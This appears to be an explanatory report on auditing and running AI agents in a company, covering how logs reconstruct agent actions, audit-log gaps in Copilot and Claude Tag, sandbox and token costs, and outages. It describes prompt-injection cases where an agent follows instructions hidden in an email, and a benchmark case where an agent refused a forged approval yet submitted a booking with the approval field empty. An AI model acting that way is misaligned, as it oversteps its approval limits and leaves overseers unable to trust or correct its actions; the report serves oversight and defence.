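| Who asked | Yes, if people have to log in | Often, as the session's user | Only if the harness passes it on | Only if the account is personal or the token names the user |
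| What the agent read | Only what people posted there | Yes, in the tool results | Which calls returned data, and sometimes the data | Which records, if the service logs reads |
| What it decided | The agent's own account of it | The calls it chose, seldom the reasons | No | No |
| Which call it made | At most a summary | The call the model requested | The call the gateway passed on or refused | The operation that arrived |
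| Which account it used | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| What effect it had | What the agent reported | The result that came back | The result, if the gateway keeps it | Yes, ideally with the old and new values |

The hardest fact to recover is why the agent acted. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes an export that includes prompts, answers, tool calls and results, but leaves out the model's thinking. The investigator might see that the agent read an email and then changed the billing contact, but would have to infer that the email caused the change. Asking the agent in December would only produce a new explanation, from a model that may no longer have the June session in its prompt.

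The investigator also needs a way to match entries across logs. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork attaches the same `prompt.id` to every event that results from one user prompt, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The customer-record system won't have that ID unless the company sends it along with the change, for instance in a comment field. Otherwise the investigator has to match entries by time and content, which is easy if only one session accessed the record that morning but much harder if three did.

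### The June update under each arrangement

With a managed agent, the customer-record system's log shows that the agent's shared service account changed the billing contact at 10:14. The investigator searches the central transcripts for the matching call, finds the session and sees who wrote to the agent. Without the transcript, he knows only that the agent made the change, perhaps for one of ten analysts or in a scheduled task.

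The person who started a session may not be the one who asked for the change. Sam, for example, asked for vendor quotes in a thread that Jordan had started. A shared agent's record therefore needs to include a verified sender for every message.

With a personal agent, the log shows the analyst's name, which is the advantage Solace claims for delegated access. But the entry would look the same whether she typed the change herself, she asked her agent to make it, or the agent followed an instruction in a customer's email. So the company could blame her for an attack, and she could blame the agent for her own mistake. The session file on her laptop might show which of these happened, if she still has the laptop, but any program running under her account, including the agent, could have edited the file.

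If a delegated token names both the analyst and the agent, and the customer-record system copies both names into its log, an investigator can tell that the agent acted for the analyst. The investigator still needs her conversation with the agent to judge whether she wanted this particular change.

A credential broker can record the session, the call and the account together, in a place that code in the sandbox can't alter. That makes it the best starting point of the three, whichever account it uses. But it has to log the call's arguments, because a proxy that records only web addresses would show that the session contacted the customer-record system at 10:14, but perhaps not which field it changed.

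### What Claude Tag records, and what a customer can export

Anthropic lists five places to look for Claude Tag's activity: an administrators' page for scheduled work, memory and network events; the memory files; the name attached to each action; the connected services' own logs; and the session transcripts. It states that no log lists every task with the person who asked for it. An investigator can still trace code to a request because each pull request links back to its Slack thread, but tracing work on a customer record means going through the service account and the transcript.

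Only companies on the Enterprise plan can export these transcripts, using the Compliance API. A company on the cheaper Team plan has to rely mainly on Slack threads and the connected services' logs.

The export can mislead the investigator. Claude Tag's channel sessions belong to the agent, so their user field is empty. If he filters sessions by the analyst's user ID, he gets none of these and might wrongly conclude that she never used the agent. Separate fields identify who started the session and who sent each message, but either can be blank. The export also cuts each piece of text in a tool result to 10,000 bytes by default. An email at the end of a long customer history could be missing unless he requests the longer version, which allows about a megabyte.

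Anthropic said in June, when explaining Claude Tag's access model, that it records every network call made with the agent's credentials. But a July version of its documentation, *Review what Claude Tag has done*, said that the network export excludes Git and MCP traffic. Pluto Security, which sells security for AI tools, confirmed this by having the agent create a GitHub issue, which did not appear in the export for that hour or the hours around it. When Claude Tag's proxy blocked a direct web request, however, the export identified the Slack user, channel and thread.

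By December, Anthropic was calling the export "best effort" and warning that an agent may have made requests that don't appear in it. The June claim is therefore too strong for this export, although the connected service may still have a record of them.

Pluto Security also reported that the list of scheduled tasks doesn't show who created each one. According to Anthropic's documentation, both in July and now, a details window shows that name, so this is probably a smaller problem than Pluto suggests. Work that uses an employee's own connectors is harder for colleagues to check because, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*, only the employee can open the session that contains the detailed steps.

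Transcripts can also disappear before anyone needs them. Anthropic sets no default expiry for them, but deleting a Slack channel deletes its transcripts. Deletions that start in Slack don't appear in the customer's audit log. Someone tidying up old channels in September could remove the only link between the analyst's request and the June change.

OpenAI's shared workspace agents have a more detailed event log in some respects. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists events for each run, each connector call requested and completed, and each use of memory, in files that nobody can alter. In Slack, however, these agents generally use shared connections too. OpenAI keeps the files for only 30 days, according to its *Compliance API documentation*, so a company loses any it hasn't downloaded by then.

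### Entries missing from Microsoft's logs

An investigator would normally trust the service's own log most, but that log can also be wrong. In July 2025, the security training company Pistachio was testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that when someone asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot produced the summary, but the audit log didn't show that it had read the file. heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry.

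Normally, the log marks such access as a Copilot interaction, so the analyst's investigator could tell it apart from a person opening the file directly. Pistachio found the flaw by chance, so ordinary users may have triggered it without meaning to. A researcher at another security company, Zenity, had reported it a year earlier. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 but told Pistachio that it didn't plan to inform customers. The fix can't restore the missing entries, so a company investigating events from before the fix can't treat the lack of an entry as proof that Copilot didn't access a file.

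Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that four kinds of administrative change in Microsoft's tool for building agents left no entry in the audit log. These included removing an agent's login requirement and switching off its conversation log. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public, stopped recording its conversations and published the result without leaving an entry in the audit log.

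### What desktop agents leave out

In March 2026, Anthropic warned that Cowork's activity didn't appear in its audit logs, Compliance API or data exports, and advised companies that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. Anthropic addressed much of this in August, when *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta that gives Enterprise customers transcripts from both products.

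Anthropic builds the transcripts of local sessions on its own servers from the requests that reach its models, so malware on the analyst's laptop can't delete them. But the harness on the laptop supplies the tool results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts don't show "what occurred on the device". If the agent runs a script that changes 200 records and prints "done", the transcript contains the command and the word "done". The script's contents appear only if the agent sent them to the model.

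Cowork can also stream events to a company's own monitoring system. These events show whether a user approved each tool action, rejected it or had allowed it in advance, which would help in the analyst's case. However, the program that sends the events runs inside the agent's own virtual machine, and Anthropic notes that events are lost without an error if the network rules don't allow the monitoring system's address. Claude Code has a similar limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, it doesn't pass its monitoring settings to the commands and MCP servers it starts, so a script's own requests won't appear in the monitoring system unless someone sets that up separately.

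| Gap | Latest known status |
| :-- | :-- |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot read files without a proper audit entry | Closed in August 2025, but earlier entries are still missing |
| Copilot Studio didn't log four kinds of administrative change | All four worked in October 2025; two were unreliable again in November, and Microsoft couldn't reproduce the fault in March 2026 |
| Claude Tag's network export omitted Git and MCP traffic | Not safely closed; Anthropic doesn't promise a complete export |
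| Cowork was missing from the Compliance API | Closed for Enterprise customers in August 2026, in beta |
| Some Claude Code sessions are missing from the Compliance API | Open for cloud sessions, sessions that use a developer API key and sessions through other cloud platforms |

The last gap matters for personal agents because an engineer may be able to keep her sessions out of the company's record just by using a different key.

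### WeClawArena's rule, and gateways that agents can avoid

*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 124 tasks in which several people's personal agents work together, such as booking a trip that needs a manager's approval. The agents' messages, tool calls and file changes all pass through a gateway, which records each action, who took it, any earlier actions it drew on and any approval involved. Each task has one ordinary version and four in which an attacker interferes through messages, files or database entries. Afterwards, a judging model reads the records and decides whether the attack caused harm.

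Wang and colleagues don't accept a run as evidence that an attack succeeded if an action that affects the result can bypass both the gateway and the recorded workspaces. When an attack seems to fail, they report that the agent resisted only if the record contains a refusal or a block. Otherwise, they report only that they observed no success.

One case shows why the call itself belongs in the record. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 refused to use a forged approval number and collected new consents from the travellers, but then submitted the booking with the approval field empty. The booking therefore skipped the approval even though the conversation contained a refusal. In 117 of the 1,152 successful attacks, the agents also finished the task, so their users would have had little reason to investigate.

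Even complete records leave some doubt. Two judging models given the same evidence had an agreement score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Suppose the company of 400 sends its agents' calls through a gateway, but one engineer's agent can also use a database token on her laptop. Rows disappear from the database, and the gateway's log contains no deletion. The company can't use the log to rule out her agent, which could have connected directly. It needn't discard the log, as Wang and colleagues would discard a run, because the entries are still good evidence that calls took place. But until the company closes the direct route, a missing entry isn't evidence that no call was made.

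The company can close this gap by keeping the credentials off laptops and having each service accept the agents' accounts only from the gateway's address. It can then compare each service's log with the gateway's. If the customer-record system shows 31 changes under the agent's account in a day and the gateway shows 30, either one change took another route or the gateway failed to log it. This check is an advantage of giving the agent its own account, because under the analyst's account her manual edits would be mixed with the agent's unless the token distinguished them.

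Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a signed log, in beta, that records access to customers' prompts and responses. Anthropic can only add to it, and customers can check it independently. Such a log would show whether someone had altered an entry, but it wouldn't have helped with Copilot, which never wrote the entry properly.

### Privacy, and how much text to keep

A full transcript is the best evidence of what an agent read because it contains a copy of that material. The support team's transcripts therefore include customers' names, phone numbers and complaints. Anthropic doesn't mask credentials or personal data in the transcripts it exports from employees' machines, so the company has to guard its copies as closely as it would a gateway's logs.

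Employees also lose some privacy. Authorised administrators can export messages from ChatGPT conversations that an employee has locked with a PIN. If someone deletes a Slack message that Claude Tag has already read, the message stays in the transcript, and so do messages from guests outside the company. Administrators have no setting to delete a single thread's transcript.

Cowork's event stream records less by default. Current versions leave out the text of prompts and tool inputs unless that setting is changed, though they always include email addresses and the paths of connected folders. For the June update, events without text might show that the analyst's agent used the customer-record tool twice. They wouldn't include the email containing the instruction to change the billing contact, so the investigator would know whose agent was involved but not that an attacker had misled it.

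As a reasonable compromise, the company could keep basic details of every call for two years, keep a session's full text for one year if the agent changed something, and keep all other text for 60 days. The June session would then still be available in December, while a June conversation in which someone only looked up a figure would be gone by September. The company would have to apply these periods to exported copies, because Claude Tag's retention setting can't exempt a channel or a person. The company should also require a second person's approval before anyone reads a transcript, and log each reading.

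### A test of whether investigators can reconstruct events

None of these vendors or researchers compared how well people can reconstruct events under the three arrangements. The company could test this with decoy customer records. Staff would make 30 changes under each arrangement while an observer noted what happened. The changes would come from a person working by hand, an agent following a request, a scheduled task, a thread with two people, a hidden instruction and a script that avoids the gateway.

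Six months later, investigators who weren't involved would receive only the records that the company normally keeps. They would try to establish the six facts for each change. They would also look into some changes that never happened, since a good record should let a company rule things out. The company would measure:

- how many facts they got right, with "can't tell" counted separately from wrong answers
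- how often they named the wrong person, or mistook an agent's action for a person's
- how often they ruled out an action that had in fact bypassed the gateway
- how long each case took and how many logs they needed
- how much unrelated personal text they had to read.

Testing 30 changes per arrangement would reveal large differences but not rare errors. If investigators never named the wrong person in 30 cases, the true rate of wrong accusations could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). Wrong accusations deserve the most weight because the company might discipline an innocent person. An arrangement that left investigators unsure more often but led them to accuse fewer people wrongly could well be the better choice.

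## What each arrangement costs to run

The costs of running an agent are staff time to set up and revoke access, computers to run its code, the model provider's charges for the text it processes, maintenance of the integrations, and work lost during outages. Vendors publish prices for computing and model use but almost nothing about staff time, so the labour figures here are illustrations for the 400-person company.

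### Setting up access and ending it

The figure of 4,800 grants for personal access is the total if all 400 employees need all 12 services. The real number will be lower, because a support analyst has no use for the deployment tools. If each employee needed five services, it would be 2,000. A managed agent could instead have three accounts per service, such as one that can read, one that can also edit and one that can delete, for a total of 36 accounts. A broker that uses each person's own token still has up to 4,800 grants, but keeps them in one place.

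| Event | Keys or tokens on laptops | Each person's tokens in a broker | A shared agent's own accounts |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| First setup | Up to 4,800 grants on 400 machines | Up to 4,800 grants in one store | Up to 36 credentials in one store |
| An employee leaves | Up to 12 revocations, one at each service | One change to stop the broker using her tokens, then up to 12 revocations that it may be able to automate | No credentials to revoke, but someone ends her access to the agent and checks the tasks she scheduled |
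| One service's credentials need replacing | Up to 400 people log in again or paste a new key | An administrator deletes the old tokens together, but up to 400 people may have to log in again | An administrator replaces up to three credentials |

If 60 people leave in a year and each revocation takes five minutes, the laptop arrangement requires 720 revocations, or 12 per person, which take 60 hours. With a broker that automates them, staff make 60 changes in about five hours. The difference shrinks if closing someone's single sign-on account also ends their access to every service, though a fixed key may still work.

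The managed agent also creates a lot of work when an administrator who has seen its keys leaves, because the company should then replace all 36.

A broker saves much less time when a service's credentials need replacing, because each person may have to consent again. At five minutes each, 400 people would spend about 33 hours in total. An administrator who can consent for the whole company would save most of that time.

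The count of 36 is also low partly because three permission levels can't capture many distinctions, such as the support analysts' separate customer lists. Designing the agent's permissions and reviewing its channels takes additional staff time.

Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* says that "Admins configure access once; everyone else just types @Claude." This fairly describes the launch. Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread* also says that users need no setup of their own, but the agent starts without access to any outside system, and administrators must connect each one. Anthropic advises the owner of the company's Claude account and a Slack administrator to be online together for the launch, because the code that links the two systems expires after 15 minutes.

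### Why moving the harness made sessions start faster

When Anthropic ran its harness inside the container, every session had to wait for the container to clone the repository, start its process and fetch pending events before the model could begin, even if the session never ran any code. With the harness outside, the model can begin as soon as the harness has read the session log, and the service creates a container only when the model requests one. Anthropic reports that this cut the median time until the first piece of the answer by roughly 60% and the 95th percentile by over 90%.

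The slowest sessions probably gained most because they had waited longest for their containers. The analyst's usage lookup, which goes through a tool outside the sandbox, might not need a container at all. A session that runs code still waits for one, but later. Anthropic doesn't give the times in seconds or say whether whole tasks finished sooner. The improvement doesn't depend on who holds the credentials, so a company that hosts personal agents centrally could get it too.

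*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how long sandboxes take to start. A sandbox whose image (the packaged files it runs from) wasn't yet on the host machine took 17.4 seconds to start and load three Python packages. Downloading and unpacking one layer of the image took 15.0 of those seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with a package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. The comparison slightly favours snapshots, because each held only one of the three packages.

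Larger snapshots take longer to restore. In the researchers' tests, the time was about

0.32 seconds + 0.0031 seconds × size in megabytes,

so a 500 MB snapshot would take about 1.9 seconds. A smaller snapshot is more likely to lack something the agent needs. One of theirs took 0.44 seconds to restore, but a script that also needed the machine-learning library PyTorch then spent 14.8 seconds importing it. Preparing the right snapshot in advance is hard, because in 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

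Stripe and Browserbase prepare their machines before anyone asks for them. Stripe aims to have a devbox ready within ten seconds, and keeps a pool of them with repositories already cloned and caches filled. Browserbase rebuilds its snapshot every 30 minutes, so a new sandbox only has to fetch the last few code changes. Both companies therefore pay for some work that nobody uses, and neither publishes the cost.

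The expense may still be worthwhile. Suppose each of the 400 employees sends ten requests on each of 21 working days, or 84,000 requests a month in total. If every request started a new sandbox and made its user wait an extra 17 seconds, the employees would together lose about 400 hours a month. In practice, people do something else while an agent works, and many requests reuse a running sandbox, so the loss would be much smaller.

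### A month of sandboxes for 400 people

E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, charges for the processors and memory allocated to a sandbox while it runs, and nothing while it is paused. Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists charges for memory and disk while the sandbox is awake, but for processor time only while code is using it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a flat rate of $0.08 an hour for its hosted agent sessions, not counting the time a session spends waiting for a person.

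The estimates in the table rest on these assumptions:

- A month has 730 hours and 21 working days.
- Each of the 400 people has one sandbox, in which an agent works for two hours per working day.
- An always-on sandbox runs for all 730 hours, while an on-demand one runs only while the agent is working.
- On Cloudflare, a working agent uses 20% of its processor capacity and an idle one uses none. The 20% comes from the example in Cloudflare's *New CPU Pricing for Containers and Sandboxes* (2025).
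- The totals leave out model use, subscriptions, network traffic, logs and tax.

Always-on sandboxes run for 292,000 hours a month under these assumptions, and on-demand ones for 16,800.

| Service and size | Price per hour | Always on | On demand |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| E2B default: 2 processors, 0.5 GiB of memory | $0.109 | $31,800 | $1,830 |
| E2B: 2 processors, 8 GiB | $0.230 | $67,280 | $3,870 |
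| Cloudflare: 2 processors, 8 GiB, 16 GB of disk | $0.105 working, $0.076 idle | $22,690 | $1,760 |
| Anthropic hosted session | $0.08 running, free when idle | $1,340 | $1,340 |

E2B's subscription would add about $650 a month in either case. According to E2B's *Billing & limits*, the $150 plan allows 100 sandboxes at once, and capacity for 500 more costs $500. Even with on-demand sandboxes, 400 users working two hours each in an eight-hour day would average 100 at a time, so they would sometimes exceed the plan's limit. The plan also limits a sandbox to 24 hours of continuous running, so an always-on sandbox would have to pause at least once a day.

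The on-demand figures are somewhat too low because they were calculated as if sandboxes stop as soon as work ends. Browserbase's sandboxes stop after 30 minutes without activity. If each employee had four sessions a day and a vendor charged for the idle half hour after each, paid time would double from two hours to four.

Always-on sandboxes are expensive, but personal agents seldom need them. E2B can pause a sandbox automatically and keep its state, and Cloudflare's personal workspaces start containers only when needed. An agent on the user's laptop has no hosting bill. Computing costs are therefore only a weak reason to choose a managed agent.

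A company that hosts its own sandboxes has to decide how many can share a machine. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured 144 coding tasks and found that memory, not processor capacity, was the main limit. An agent's software needed a steady 185 MB or so, but tool calls caused bursts of memory use that reached up to 15.4 times the average. Reserving enough memory for every peak leaves most of it unused, but if the company reserves less, the operating system may kill a sandbox in the middle of a task.

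### What it costs to ask in words

The analyst doesn't use a model when she presses a button that runs a fixed usage query. If she instead asks an agent to look up the usage and update the record, the harness calls the model three times and sends the whole conversation so far each time. Providers charge for this text by the token, which here means a word or part of a word, not an access token.

Suppose each call sends 5,000 tokens and the model writes 600 in total. On Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, the request costs

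3 × 5,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 600 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.072.

At seven cents each, 84,000 requests a month would cost about $6,000, over three times the on-demand bill for E2B's default sandboxes. Similarly, in Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session, running the session accounts for only $0.08 of the $0.58 total.

Anthropic doesn't charge for Claude Tag to read channels or give short replies from what it already knows, but *Set a spend limit* states that the company publishes no guidance on the cost of a task. The document recommends setting a limit for the first month and watching what each channel spends.

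A skilled user with a shell can avoid many model calls by having the agent write a script once and then running it herself. If she can only send the agent messages, she has to ask each time, unless the central team adds a button for the job or schedules it. Managed agents can also reduce model use by doing more of the work in ordinary code. Stripe's minions run code checkers and push changes in fixed steps without a model, which Stripe says saves tokens. Browserbase's agent filters and reformats data in code before any of it reaches the model.

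### How long tool lists use up the model's context

The model also has to read descriptions of its tools. PayPal connects its agents to more than 2,000 tools through one gateway. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) reports that the full list of descriptions took up 140,200 tokens at the start of every conversation, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context window, the most text the model could take in at once. PayPal replaced the list with two tools, one that searches for suitable tools and one that runs them, which together take up about 1,300 tokens. Each search adds about 2,500 tokens of descriptions.

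Tool descriptions can also fill much of the context window in smaller systems. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a server whose 98 tool descriptions took about 23,000 tokens, or 60–73% of the window of small models running on laptops. The models did not call 39 of those tools in any scored trial. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), loading descriptions only when needed reduced their share of the window from as much as 40% to under 5%.

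How much money this saves depends on caching. A provider can store text it has already processed and charge less when the same text arrives again. The table applies Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5 to the analyst's three-call request, assuming she used PayPal's tools and the token counts stayed the same. The tool search row includes one extra model call.

| How the model gets its tools | Added cost per request |
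| :-- | --: |
| Full list, no caching | $1.68 |
| Full list, first request after the cache expires | $0.76 |
| Full list, already in the cache | $0.08 |
| Tool search, no caching | $0.07 |

PayPal's 99% reduction in tokens would save very little money per request when the tool list is already cached. Anthropic's basic cache lasts five minutes from its last use, so a busy shared agent with one tool list could keep that list cached all day. An employee who asks her own agent something once an hour would usually pay the higher, uncached price.

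Caching doesn't free any space in the context window. Anthropic's larger current models accept a million tokens, though, so PayPal's list would fill about 14% of their window instead of 70%. Saha and colleagues also argue that a long list makes a model choose tools less accurately, but they base this on earlier research and didn't measure it at PayPal.

Searching for tools takes time and can miss the right one. PayPal designed its search to take 500 milliseconds. The median was 440, but 5% of searches took longer than 936. In tests, the right tool came first for 38 of 45 queries and was in the top five for 43. When the right tool isn't in the results, the agent has to search again or give up.

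### Differences between harnesses

The choice of harness may matter more than how the agent connects to its tools. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave seven harnesses the same six-step job in a GitHub repository and checked the repository afterwards instead of trusting the agents' reports. With only command-line tools, the median input for a successful run ranged from 14,660 tokens under one harness to 410,797 under another, a factor of 28. The mix of models differed between harnesses, so the exact factor is uncertain, but repeated runs of the same setup typically differed by only about 1.5 times.

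The same study compared MCP tools with command-line tools and found no consistent difference in token use. In 13 matched pairs, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Across both kinds of tool, the median failed run used about twice as many tokens as a successful one.

A central team can test several harnesses and choose an efficient one for everybody. If 400 people choose their own, some will pick an expensive one without knowing it. But a company can standardise the harness for personal agents too, as Ramp did with Glass, so this saving doesn't require a managed agent. The study covered a single coding task, and the most expensive harnesses are general-purpose tools that may be worth their cost on more varied work.

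### Maintaining tools on one server or 400 laptops

Integrations need continual work because services change their interfaces and tool servers need security updates. With a central server like Stripe's Toolshed, engineers make each change once. Browserbase estimates that each integration takes less than an afternoon on its own system, which suggests that connecting 12 services would take about a week. The estimate doesn't include later repairs.

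Suppose instead that each laptop runs 12 local servers, each with one update a month. That makes 144 updates a year per laptop, or 57,600 installations across all laptops. Software can do nearly all of these automatically. If 1% fail and each failure takes 20 minutes to fix, support staff spend 192 hours a year fixing them. Until the failed updates are fixed, some employees run older versions, so a request that works for one analyst may fail for another.

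A central team avoids those failures but creates a queue. If each employee asks for a new tool or wider access twice a year, and each request takes half an hour, the team spends 400 hours a year handling requests. That is more than the 192 hours it saved, though employees who set up their own tools also spend unrecorded time doing so. The delay can matter more than the labour. Someone who needs a new connection the same day may wait days for approval, and will be tempted to paste a key into a file instead.

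At PayPal, personal agents use centrally maintained tools. Employees connect through programs such as Claude Code, ChatGPT and Cursor, and a gateway gives all of them the same catalogue. Changes to a tool can take up to 15 minutes to appear in the search, but that delay is minor compared with the work of updating every laptop.

### Outages, spending limits and dependence on a vendor

If a central agent serving 400 people is unavailable for 0.5% of a 2,000-hour working year, each person loses ten hours of access, or 4,000 hours in total. If 400 separate setups each fail for 0.5% of the time, the total is the same, but on average only two people are affected at once, and a colleague can usually help them. A central failure stops everyone at once but needs only one repair, while the separate failures may need hundreds. Personal agents can also fail together, because many depend on the same model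 provider.

When the managed agent is unavailable, the amount of work that stops depends on what people can do without it. The support analyst can log in to the customer-record system and type the figure herself. An employee who can reach the usage database only through the agent has to wait, so the company should keep some direct access for urgent work.

Good design limits the damage from smaller failures. If a harness crashes, Anthropic can start a new one that continues from the session log. PayPal's gateway removes a failing server's tools from its search results and restores them once the server recovers. If the search fails, the gateway sends the full tool list instead. PayPal recorded no such fallback in 24 hours, but one day is too short to show how often the system fails.

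A managed agent can also run out of budget. When Claude Tag reaches its monthly spending limit, it stops and reports in the thread that it couldn't finish. One busy channel could use up the whole company's budget unless administrators set a limit for each channel. Without an overall limit, a company on an invoiced Enterprise plan has no upper bound on its bill. Enterprise customers can see each person's spending in a channel, but Anthropic notes that some spending isn't attributed to anyone, such as spending on work the agent started by itself after another app posted a message.

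Vendors can also change their prices and products. Until November 2025, Cloudflare charged for a container's whole processor allocation rather than only the part used. In its example, an hour on one processor at 20% use cost $0.072 under the old method and costs about $0.014 under the new one. A future change might raise customers' costs instead. A company that has built its work around Claude Tag can't move that work to another model provider, because Claude Tag runs only on Anthropic's own service.

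The company of 400 can make a later move cheaper by keeping its tools on its own MCP servers and its written instructions in its own repository. PayPal's gateway works with six unmodified client programs from three providers, so PayPal could replace an agent and keep the integrations. It would still have to test how the new agent behaves with each tool, and its staff would have to learn to use the new agent.
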